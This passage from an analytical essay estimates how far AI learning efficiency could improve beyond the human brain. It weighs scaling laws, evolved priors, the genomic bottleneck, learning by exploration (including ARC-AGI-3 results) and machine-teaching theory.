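The brain's size could explain some of its advantage, because larger models need less data to reach the same loss. Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, while the brain has 100 trillion synapses. But he argues that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data a balanced model needs by only about ten times. The original scaling-law constants give a factor of about 9, and the refitted ones about 7. For a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, growing to the size of a brain would cut the data needed by a factor of 2 to 5. Size therefore accounts for less than 1 of the 5 OOMs.

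That limit applies to models near the balance point, and many models are far from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on much more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Under the formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 80 to 170 times less data, or about 2 OOMs less, if it had unlimited parameters. Self-driving cars may be an extreme case, since their software has to run on a computer small enough to fit in the car. The law also doesn't cover whether a small improvement in loss greatly improves learning from a few examples, so size could matter more than Patel allows.

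Text from the internet has been cheap, so developers have usually added new text instead of getting more out of the text they had. Repeating the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as giving the model four times as much new text, which is worth 0.6 OOMs. Developers can also train a model to write new documents based on related pairs of old ones. This has given up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. Together these methods might reduce the data needed by about 1 OOM.

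A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but by then she has spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A network that starts from nothing has to learn all of that from driving data. Patel counts the 16 years and still finds a gap of at least 3–4 orders of magnitude. Nobody has shown a general learning algorithm that could learn from the equivalent of 18 years of videos, games and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Someone who doubts that humans have a real lead could reply that such a model would be too large for a car, but that prediction is untested.

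Differences in starting point matter less for skills that a model learns after its main training. A trained language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, apparently as efficiently as a person. For deeper skills, Patel writes, developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples and grading criteria, and a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice. On those figures, the student still learns from 2–3 orders of magnitude fewer attempts per problem, even though both learners already have a general education.

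**Evolved priors and the senses.** If a child's sensory experience counts as data at Patel's rate, it removes about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a little more, from the human lead. Together with size and better use of text, it would explain most of the 5-OOM lead in language data, before counting evolution's contribution. If sensory experience doesn't count, more than half of the lead would remain. How much of the lead these factors explain therefore depends mostly on how much of what a child sees and hears is useful for becoming an expert.

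Several ways to close the human lead in data efficiency use more compute, which matters for the software ceiling. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It planned inside a learned model of the game and learned repeatedly from its old play, so it used much more computation on every second of experience. This is a good tradeoff for a developer who is short of data. But if all gains in data efficiency came this way, AI could match people's data efficiency and still be no closer to their compute efficiency, which is the gap that the first 2–6 OOMs of the headroom measure.

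## What evolution built into the human learner

Any set of observations fits many different rules. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 will probably guess that 8 comes next, but 10 fits just as well if each number is the sum of the two before it. A learner therefore needs some tendency to expect certain patterns before it has seen any data, and this tendency is called its inductive prior. A good prior greatly reduces the experience a learner needs, while one that doesn't match the world increases it. For example, convolutional networks, which developers have long used to recognise images, look for the same patterns in every part of a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

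Evolution could have given people an inductive prior in several forms:

- Innate knowledge is ability that needs little or no learning, such as newborns' preference for looking at face-like patterns.
- Innate learning rules determine how experience changes the brain's synapses.
- Innate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company, determine what a child finds rewarding and therefore what she spends her time on.
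- The brain's layout determines which regions exchange signals, and in what order they mature.

Once developers have worked out a learning rule, a drive or a layout, they can copy it into any number of AI systems. A large body of innate knowledge could be harder to reproduce, because developers would have to write it down or train for it piece by piece.

### The compute behind the brain's design

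Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation that produced the brain. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her derivation. Cotra assumed that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they would have performed about 1e25 FLOP per second, or 10,000 per animal. She multiplied this total by 1e16 seconds, for roughly a billion years of evolution, to get 1e41 FLOP. A billion years is closer to 3e16 seconds, but a factor of 3 is small compared with the uncertainty in the nematode assumption.

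At about 3e28 FLOP a year, the company in Davidson and Houlden's example would need about 3 trillion years to perform 1e41 FLOP, over 200 times the age of the universe.

Ahuja and Schmidt checked the anchor using the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. An earlier calculation had converted that energy into FLOP at Landauer's limit, an efficiency that no animal comes close to. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human body and the human brain, and got upper bounds of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, 4–6 OOMs lower than the earlier calculation. Both are below Cotra's figure, but the company would still need more than 600 billion years to perform even 2e40 FLOP.

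Repeating evolution's search could also take more computation than estimated here, partly because these estimates leave out simulating an environment. Intelligent life can make such estimates only on a planet where it has evolved, so life on Earth may have been lucky. If it was, a fresh search would usually take longer.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, according to Epoch AI, and it had little effect on her forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that her estimates barely change if you keep only the anchor based on the brain's own computing power. The evolution anchor has even less bearing on whether AI can reach human ability, because ASARA is assumed to reach it after 1e28 FLOP of training, a ten-trillionth of evolution's total. A sceptic therefore has to argue that evolution may have found priors that make human learning efficient, and that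 ASARA's developers may never find any as good.

### Animals that are born ready

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms, which supports the sceptic's case. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders are born ready to hunt. An animal that had to learn such things by trial and error might not survive long enough to benefit, so natural selection favours brains that work from the start or need very little experience.

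Zador's argument, like the earlier comparison with fine-tuning, implies that measuring a network's whole training against a childhood overstates how efficiently the child learns. If evolved priors accounted for the whole gap of 4 OOMs between ASARA and the human learner, and developers could obtain none of those priors, the headroom would fall from 11 OOMs to 7.

Zador's best examples, though, are about moving and hunting, while estimates of the software ceiling are about research. Humans are also unusually helpless at birth and take 15 or 20 years to grow up, so they seem to rely more on learning than colts do, even if that learning depends on inherited mechanisms.

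### How much fits in a genome

The genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one at a time, so human priors have to be compact. Zador's paper calculates that identifying one neuron among the brain's 1e11 takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take about 3.7e15 bits. The genome's 3 billion letters carry at most 2 bits each, or 6e9 bits in total, which is about 600,000 times too few. Davidson and Houlden's lower figure of 1e9 may be fairer, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

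Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck, and he thinks it may help animals as well as limit them. A genome with no room for special cases has to rely on rules that work in many situations.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them, so a short description could generate all the weights. For several standard designs compressed by several orders of magnitude, the larger network's performance before any training of its own approached that of a fully trained network. On the more complex problems, the compressed networks were also better at learning new tasks.

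This result makes it more plausible that a genome can carry a lot of useful ability, though the networks were tiny compared with a brain. It also suggests that developers could reuse priors by compressing what one model has learned into the starting point for the next. But the researchers still had to use ordinary training to find the weights worth compressing, so their method makes it easy to pass on a good prior but not to discover one.

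### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes goes further than Zador, arguing in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack. He points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. He thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Even if that is wrong, he says, the whole brain's algorithm has to fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

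Byrnes guesses that an AI with this core could learn to think at a human level and speed on something like a single gaming graphics card. He expects its training to take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Google's PaLM, a large 2022 model, took about 2.5e24 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2.5e21, which is 400 times less than the human baseline and 6.6 OOMs less than ASARA's training. If he is right, no offset is needed for evolved priors, and a learner not much more capable than a person could achieve about 2.6 OOMs of the gains beyond the brain.

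*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives Byrnes's reasons for expecting AI to beat the human baseline. Cotra had multiplied the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human-made things usually take far more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Byrnes considers this double-counting, because Carlsmith's estimate is of the FLOP a computer needs to do the brain's work, and so already includes any inefficiency in translating neurons into arithmetic.

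Byrnes thinks the factor should be well below 1, because developers who understand an algorithm don't have to simulate the neurons that run it. He gives the example of a circuit of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating every neuron would take a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer could produce the same wave with one line of code that uses a sine function.

This is a good argument about how much computing power the brain's algorithm needs, but it assumes that researchers already have the algorithm. Byrnes says he wrote the post on assumptions he doesn't "exactly believe", including that people could understand the algorithm if they saw it. He doesn't defend the figure of one graphics card in *Foom & Doom 1* either. The size of the genome can't tell us how much computing power is needed, because a short program can still take a very long time to run. But the genome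 is small enough to make it hard to believe that AI needs an enormous stock of innate knowledge.

### Short but hard to find

A 100-bit password fits on a sticky note, but guessing it would take around 1e30 attempts. The brain's design could also be short to describe but hard to find. The length of a description determines how hard it is to store and copy, but has little to do with how many failures come before it.

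Small instructions can also matter a great deal. When the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and his colleagues simulated the developing visual cortex, their model learned nothing useful unless they trained the pathway that locates objects before connecting the pathway that identifies them. An instruction to train one part first takes very few bits, but someone who didn't know it might conclude that the learning rule was useless.

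Testing a learning rule properly means training a learner with it. If each test takes 1e24 FLOP, the compute used in a human lifetime of learning, the company in Davidson and Houlden's example could run about 30,000 tests a year. Suppose that 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees, with a new generation every 20 years. About 3e10 individuals then lived in that period. If each counts as one test, the company would need a million years to run as many. Evolution also started from an ape that was already very good at learning.

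Cotra's genome anchor roughly estimates how much compute a smarter search than evolution's would take. According to Epoch AI, it assumes that an AI has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and that developers must train them on data points that each cover years of experience. Unlike evolution, the developers could use gradients, which show how to change each parameter to improve the result. The median estimate is about 1e33 FLOP, 8 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

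The company would still need about 30,000 years to perform 1e33 FLOP. But that figure assumes 2020 methods, which a software intelligence explosion would improve. If 5 orders of magnitude of software progress carried over to the search, the search would take about four months. It could therefore slow progress early in an explosion and matter much less later.

Researchers could also avoid most full-length tests. Byrnes expects them to need only one or two full training runs, along with many smaller studies. He cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which he believes had a single full run with settings worked out from smaller ones. Researchers can also look inside a failed model to see what went wrong, which evolution never could. Small studies are less helpful for priors whose benefits take years to appear. A drive that makes a three-year-old take things apart might help her a lot as an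 engineer, but a short experiment would record the damage and miss the later benefit.

Byrnes accepts that simple ideas can take a long time to find. His example is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework. People can now learn that framework from a textbook, so a long search for an idea doesn't have to lower the limit on how far AI software can improve.

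### Taking away people's priors

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal, Pathak and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps human players. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door. People given almost no instructions finished it in about two minutes. The researchers then gave new players versions with the same rules and map but different graphics, each of which hid one kind of clue.

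People took two to three times as long to finish the game when plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, so that nobody could recognise a key or a spike. Misleading pictures, such as dangers that looked like treats, slowed them down even more. People also took two to three times as long when they couldn't see which surfaces would hold them up or let them climb. Hiding the difference between objects and background, or making things of the same kind look different, made the game take about four times as long. With all these clues hidden at once, it took over 20 minutes.

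The researchers gave the same versions to a learning program with a built-in reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict. Hiding the meaning of the pictures, the objects or the climbable surfaces made little difference, because the program had no prior knowledge of them. But it was slower when things of the same kind stopped looking alike. This fits its design, since it processed the screen with a convolutional network, which has a built-in prior about visual similarity.

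The program needed about 4 million actions, or 37 hours of play, to solve the original game, so people were about 1,000 times as fast. With every clue hidden, people were still about 100 times as fast. Visual priors therefore account for about 1 of the 3 OOMs in the human lead on this game. The remaining 2 OOMs don't all come from a better learning algorithm, because the players still had a lot of other knowledge, such as what a video game is and that there is probably something to reach.

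The experiment can't show which of the priors are innate, because all the players had years of experience. The researchers observed that the clues whose absence hurt players most are the ones children can use earliest. Infants have some notion of an object within a few months of birth, but learn what particular objects mean much later. This could be because evolution supplied the early priors, or because babies learn them first and then use them to learn the rest.

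### Skills too recent for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may have given us "a small amount of the most useful information possible", and that the case for this is strong for vision, hearing and movement. He remembers being excited about cars at five, and is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive. A five-year-old spends most of his time at home and hasn't seen much variety, so his vision probably had help from evolution. All our ancestors needed to move well too, which might explain why people pick up physical skills so much faster than robots in the real world.

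He doesn't think this explains mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people learn these reliably as well, he concluded, they "might have just better machine learning, period". He suspects a general principle is behind it and has opinions about what it is, but said he couldn't discuss them freely.

A sceptic about AI might reply that old priors can help people learn new skills, which seems right. Someone who pictures numbers along a line is using a sense of space much older than arithmetic, and people may find it easy to program because they already understand instructions, goals and other people's plans. But priors that help with tasks our ancestors never faced would have to be general. General priors are the most likely to fit in a short description, and researchers have the most reason to look for them.

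Sutskever sees human learning as proof that AI could learn as well as humans do. He allows that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make them harder to match, though the range of 2–6 orders of magnitude already partly accounts for this.

Evolved drives may be simple too. Sutskever describes our emotions as mostly inherited from earlier mammals, with a little adjustment since, plus some social emotions that other mammals may lack. He thinks they still serve us well in a very different world because they are simple. He mentions hunger as an exception, since it doesn't guide people correctly when food is abundant. Developers who designed drives for AI could avoid such mistakes, but they would have to discover which simple drives lead to good learning.

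### What human text already supplies

A language model is trained on many descriptions of keys that open doors and spikes that hurt, so it starts with much of the information that Dubey and colleagues hid from their players. Training on video could teach it how objects move and which surfaces support weight. These priors don't have to be found by search, because people have already recorded them many times.

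The human baseline doesn't count what evolution supplies to a baby, whereas a model that starts from random weights has to use some of its training compute to learn about things like doors. Developers can reduce this compute by building on an existing model's weights, or perhaps by compressing those weights as Shuvaev and colleagues did.

Text seems much worse at supplying the ability to learn efficiently. Sutskever's main complaint about current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", even though they have read vastly more than anyone. As the previous section showed, a model with broad general knowledge still needs hundreds of times as many tries at a problem as a student does. ASARA would presumably have learned from all the useful text its developers could find, and the estimate still puts it 4 OOMs behind a person. So if evolved priors explain much of that gap,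 text probably doesn't contain them, or contains them only in a form that is hard to extract.

### An illustrative range

A reasonable offset for evolved priors is 0–2 OOMs, though this range is only illustrative and nobody has measured either end. An offset of 0 would be right if researchers eventually found priors as good as ours and reused them in so many training runs that the search added little compute to each. The small size of the genome and the speed with which people learn mathematics make this plausible. Researchers wouldn't need to copy the brain, because different priors that saved as much compute would also work.

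The upper end starts from the human lead in language data, which was about 5 OOMs. Differences in size and better use of text could explain about 2 of these, leaving 3 if a child's sensory experience doesn't count. The upper end assumes that evolved priors account for all 3, and that saving an OOM of data also saves an OOM of compute. It also assumes that text and video can supply 1 OOM, about what visual priors saved Dubey's players, and that developers search for the other 2 but never find them.

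This is probably too pessimistic, because it attributes none of the human advantage to teachers or a better learning algorithm. To argue for an offset above 2 OOMs, a sceptic would need evidence that evolved priors reduce the compute people need to learn to do research by more than a factor of 1,000, or that text and video supply even less of those priors than this estimate assumes.

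## Learning by acting in the world

A toddler learns about a cup by turning it over, dropping it and looking to see where it went, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that its developers collected and put in random order. People often call what the model lacks "embodiment", a word that covers three things software could have separately: choosing what to observe, causing what it observes, and having a body.

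People can learn by choosing what to observe, as when a student skips a chapter she already understands, or by causing what they observe, as when an engineer cuts the power to one part of a machine to see what stops. Their bodies also give them particular senses and limbs, in a world where things are heavy and take time to move. An AI that writes and runs its own programs can choose and cause its observations without a body.

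Acting on something can reveal things that no amount of watching will. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but someone who only watched could record this for years without learning whether the falling needle causes the storm. She could find out by pushing the needle down on a few sunny days.

### What choosing is worth

Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Each example is a number in that range, labeled as above or below the threshold.

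If the examples arrive at random, the learner can guess that the threshold is the lowest number labelled "above". This guess is off by more than 0.001 only if no example fell in the 0.001 just above the threshold. One example misses that range with probability 0.999, so n examples all miss it with probability 0.999^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so the learner needs about 3,000 random examples to be 95% confident that its guess is within 0.001 of the threshold.

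A learner that can choose its examples would start with 0.5, then try the middle of whichever half is left, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after 10 answers the range is 1/1,024 wide. Ten chosen examples therefore do the work of 3,000 random ones, a saving of about 2.5 OOMs. The saving grows with the precision required, because finding the threshold to within a millionth takes about 3 million random examples but only 20 chosen ones. (A teacher who already knew the threshold could do better still.)

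Each chosen question has two equally likely answers, so each answer provides one bit of information. Random examples provide much less once the range is narrow, because nearly all of them fall outside it, where the learner already knows the labels.

Choosing examples saves much less if the label is "yes" only inside a band 0.001 wide and "no" everywhere else. The learner can't start halving until it has found the band, and every "no" rules out only a tiny part of the range. Trying each thousandth in turn could take 1,000 examples, compared with about 3,000 random ones for a 95% chance of finding the band. Searching for one effective drug among thousands of unrelated compounds is a similar problem. Choosing examples also helps little with arbitrary facts, since knowing one person's phone number doesn't help you predict the next person's.

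Choosing examples may not save compute even when it greatly reduces the number needed, because working out which example to ask for also takes compute. In the threshold problem, this means calculating one average per question. For a large network, developers might run the model on many candidate examples and train it on the one it predicts worst. Running a model on a text takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so checking 100 candidates for every one used in training would take about 34 times as much compute per training example. Choosing would then save compute only if it cut the number of examples by a factor of more than about 34, though a smaller model could do the checking with less compute. The human baseline already includes the compute used for choosing, because it counts all of the brain's computing, including whatever goes into deciding where to look.

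### Kittens, toddlers and childhood

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether two learners who see the same things learn differently when only one of them causes what they see. They kept kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when they put them in pairs inside a striped cylinder. One kitten walked around in a harness. Bars linked the harness to a small basket that carried the other kitten, so that kitten saw much the same movement without producing it.

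The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as a surface came near, and they avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The carried kittens didn't put out their paws, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After 48 hours of moving freely in the light, they passed the tests too.

This is good evidence that an animal needs to cause some of its own input to match what it sees to how it moves, though the carried kittens may also have paid less attention. The quick recovery suggests the animal doesn't need much of this input. The tests covered only movement, so they offer little guidance on learning mathematics or programming.

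Infants also shape what they see. *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Linda Smith and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies that used head-mounted cameras. Very young infants see a lot of faces, mostly of the same few people. Once they can sit up and handle things, hands and objects take up more of their view. A toddler tends to hold a toy so close that it fills much of her view, while her mother, at the same table, sees many toys that look smaller.

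Sven Bambach, Smith and others tested whether such views make better training data in *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018). They recorded toddlers and parents playing with the same toys and trained image-recognition networks on what each group had seen. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys better. These networks did no exploring, so a passive learner can get some of the benefit of choosing good views from recordings of someone else's choices. But a learner probably can't learn to match its own movements to what it sees, as the kittens had to, from recordings alone.

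The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the purpose of childhood is exploration. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik (2019) observed that species with long childhoods, few young and a lot of parental care tend to be better at learning and adapting. She said this holds for primates, birds, marsupials and even butterflies. Chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat by age seven, while children in forager societies don't until about fifteen.

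Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a method from computer science that starts with a wide, noisy search and gradually narrows it. On this view, a four-year-old's impulsiveness is useful because acting on the world a lot is a good way to get data. Children also spend effort on experiments that could prove them wrong, which she says adults rarely do.

The pattern across species is a correlation, and a long childhood also gives adults more time to teach, which Gopnik considers important too. If she is right about exploration, her view supports the estimate's defenders, because she models childhood as simulated annealing, an algorithm programmers already use. She noted that machine-learning researchers set their annealing schedules by craft, without a general theory. They may therefore be using the method badly, but they could use it better without a new kind of chip.

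### What people manage without

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues against giving much weight to the senses. Blind and deaf people may be less skilled at tasks that involve the missing sense, but they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel concludes that the billions of tokens of sensory data are "not really the thing making humans smart". He adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer language tokens than he estimates for a hearing person.

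He gives no count for signers, and a child whose parents sign fluently may get about as much language as a hearing child. The argument about the senses is stronger. If a person can become a scientist without ever seeing, then video of the world, which takes a lot of compute to process, can't be essential for AI to become one. A child's sensory experience also probably explains less of humans' data advantage than a simple token count suggests.

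Losing a sense doesn't stop a child from exploring. A blind child picks things up, shakes them and asks what they are. A test of the value of action would have to look at people who could never handle objects. Some people with severe physical disabilities from birth have become researchers, which suggests that skilled hands aren't necessary for learning. But they could still choose where to look and what to ask, so there is much weaker evidence that people can learn without making such choices than that they can learn without one of the senses or the use of their limbs.

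### Exploring games that nobody explains

Choosing actions and causing effects can be tested without a body. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced 135 small games for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win.

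The designers used only ideas they consider basic to human thinking, such as objects, simple geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They also required that a million random actions not be enough to beat any level after the first. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two finished it. When the Foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means at least two of the ten testers finished each game.

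Each level's score is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared, so an AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the human figure is capped. The testers stop an AI once it has used five times the median number of human actions. An AI that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4%.

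At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so it must have failed to finish most levels. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder reported that the Foundation credited the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning that helped it explore more independently.

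On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with a harness called Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

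OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test because the harness discarded its reasoning after every action, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping the reasoning and compressing the history tripled the result. The Foundation defends its standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. The 99.9% score may be fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember their own reasoning between moves.

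ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that it used 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures presumably come from the 99.9% result, since a model that beat the typical person on nearly every level would be very unlikely to score only 62.7%. Either way, in roughly six months the best AI went from failing at this kind of exploration to doing it about as well as people.

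Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) doubted that language models could learn new ideas from a few examples, because they couldn't handle the older ARC puzzles, which require that ability. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on the first set of those puzzles and up to 90.4% on the second.

The ARC-AGI-3 result calls for caution because the games are closed and predictable, and the Foundation doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games. The Foundation believes this happened with its older puzzles, by accident or on purpose. In its tests, a version of Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made the private games quite different from the public ones. Even if practice on similar games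 did explain the rise, that would still mean software can learn to explore on existing chips.

The scores also don't show how much compute AI needs to explore well, because the Foundation doesn't count internal reasoning as an action. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. If a chip that performs 1e15 FLOP per second rents for $3 an hour, $342 pays for 114 hours. A person has about 20 minutes for a game, and the human brain also performs about 1e15 FLOP per second on the estimate used here. Astra would therefore have used about 340 times as much compute as the person.

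The true ratio is probably lower, because the price includes OpenAI's profit and chips rarely run at full speed. But it would have to be hundreds of times lower for Astra to match a person. Better exploration seems to save compute within the same model. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer moves when it thought more about each one.

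### Real time and simulated time

A computer can run a game thousands of times faster than a person could play it, but physical experience takes real time. Second Thoughts raises a related problem with long tasks. If developers adjust a model based only on whether each attempt succeeded, a month-long project provides roughly one bit of information. A person learns much more from a month of work because she notices many things along the way and tries something else when one of them surprises her.

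Developers can partly get around the slowness of learning in the real world by running many learners at once. A person is awake for about 105,000 hours by the age of 18, and 1,000 robots could collect as many hours in under five days. This wouldn't replace experience in which each step depends on the last, but waiting for such experience slows progress without limiting how far the software can eventually improve.

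The main obstacle for AI in robotics seems to be how it learns rather than the robots' bodies, which can do useful work when a person controls them. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while AI still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines after training on millions of hours of demonstrations.

Simulation avoids waiting for real-world results but uses compute in every training run. Training a model with 10 trillion parameters takes about 6e13 FLOP per data point. If each data point comes from one second in a simulated world, and simulating that second takes S FLOP, the ceiling on software improvement falls by log10(1 + S/6e13) orders of magnitude.

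A modern games console performs about 1e13 FLOP per second. Simulation at that level would mean a loss of only 0.07 OOMs, even if all the training data came from it. If a realistic simulator, perhaps a network that generates video, instead needed 1e15 FLOP for each second, the loss would be about 1.2 OOMs if all the data came from the simulator and about 0.4 if only a tenth did. Simulators that use little compute tend to be poor at things like soft materials and human behaviour, so a learner that needs realistic experience of them might need the higher figure.

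AI research needs very little experience of acting in the physical world. Its experiments run on computers, so an AI system can choose and run them without handling physical objects. The experiments use compute, and some take months. But human researchers also learn by running experiments on computers, so this compute would lower the ceiling on software improvement only to the extent that AI needed more of it than they did.

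An illustrative range for the learning-by-acting offset is 0–1 OOM. It would be 0 if AI learned to do research entirely from text and computer experiments, and 1 OOM only if simulation used nine times the learner's own compute. The sensory-loss argument and the nature of AI research both suggest that little of the data would have to come from a simulator, so the true figure is probably close to 0. To justify a larger offset, a sceptic would have to show that becoming a good researcher takes a lot of realistic physical experience that neither recordings nor simulators that use little compute can provide.

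## Learning from teachers and from culture

A child can learn from her own experience that dropped cups fall, but she won't learn calculus that way. Researchers learn most of what they know from other people. They learn some of it by imitation, copying what someone does whether or not that person meant to be copied. They learn much of it through teaching, in which someone who knows something chooses what to show or say so that the learner will pick it up.

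Imitation and teaching make cumulative culture possible by letting each generation build on what earlier ones worked out. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) reports Gergely Csibra's view that teaching is what keeps these gains from being lost, and that only humans have a natural ability to teach and be taught explicitly.

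### Two examples instead of ten

In the threshold problem, a learner needs about 3,000 random examples, or ten that it chooses itself, to come within 0.001 of the answer. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, point out that a teacher who knows the answer needs only two. If the threshold is 0.3, she can show the learner 0.2995 labeled "below" and 0.3005 labeled "above". Any threshold that fits both examples is within 0.001 of the true one. Two examples would also be enough to come within a millionth, while a learner choosing its own examples would need 20.

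No learner that chooses its own questions can match this, because it has to choose them before it knows the answer. It learns only from the replies, which carry at most one bit each. The teacher knows the answer when she picks her examples, so their positions carry information too. Picking one position out of a thousand conveys about ten bits.

Teachers help most where a learner's own search works worst. If the label is "yes" only inside a band that covers a thousandth of the range, a learner might try 1,000 examples before finding the band, while a teacher can point to it. But to teach that there is no such band, the teacher would have to show a "no" in every thousandth of the range, unless the learner trusted her to mention a band if there was one.

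The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that rules out every other concept the learner is considering. The term comes from Goldman and Kearns (1995), according to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014). For a family of concepts, it is the number needed for the concept that is hardest to teach. The teaching dimension can be far smaller than the number of random examples a learner needs, and *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

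To do this well, a teacher has to know how the pupil learns. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learner that estimates the slope of a line through zero. If the true slope is 2, one correct example (x = 1, y = 2) is enough for a learner that only fits the line. Many learning programs, though, are designed to favor small slopes, to stop them overreacting to noise. If the learner mildly favors small slopes, it would estimate 1.82 from the same example. A teacher who knew this would exaggerate the example to y = 2.2, and the learner would estimate exactly 2.

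AI developers can read the learning algorithm of the model they are teaching, which schoolteachers can't do with their students. But the classic theory assumes a learner that keeps track of every concept still consistent with its examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) counts this as a limitation, since modern learning programs don't work that way. The reduction from 3,000 examples to two is therefore weak evidence of how much good teaching would reduce the number of examples a large neural network needs.

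### What children infer from a lesson

Shafto and colleagues built a mathematical model of a teacher and a pupil who each reason about the other (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P_learner(concept | examples) ∝ P_teacher(examples | concept) × P(concept)

P_teacher(examples | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | examples)^α

The learner asks how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose these examples if a given concept were true. The teacher prefers examples that would make the learner believe the right concept, and α sets how strong that preference is. When α is 0, she chooses at random among examples that fit the concept. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. Because the learner's inference and the teacher's choice depend on each other, they started from random examples and alternated between calculating the two until nothing changed.

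They tested the model on 73 students with a game about a rectangle on a board. Eighteen of them saw the rectangle and chose two points to help somebody else guess it. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those they placed outside were close to its edge. These students and 26 others then guessed rectangles from computer-generated points that a teacher had supposedly chosen. They drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while another 29 students, who picked the points themselves, did not.

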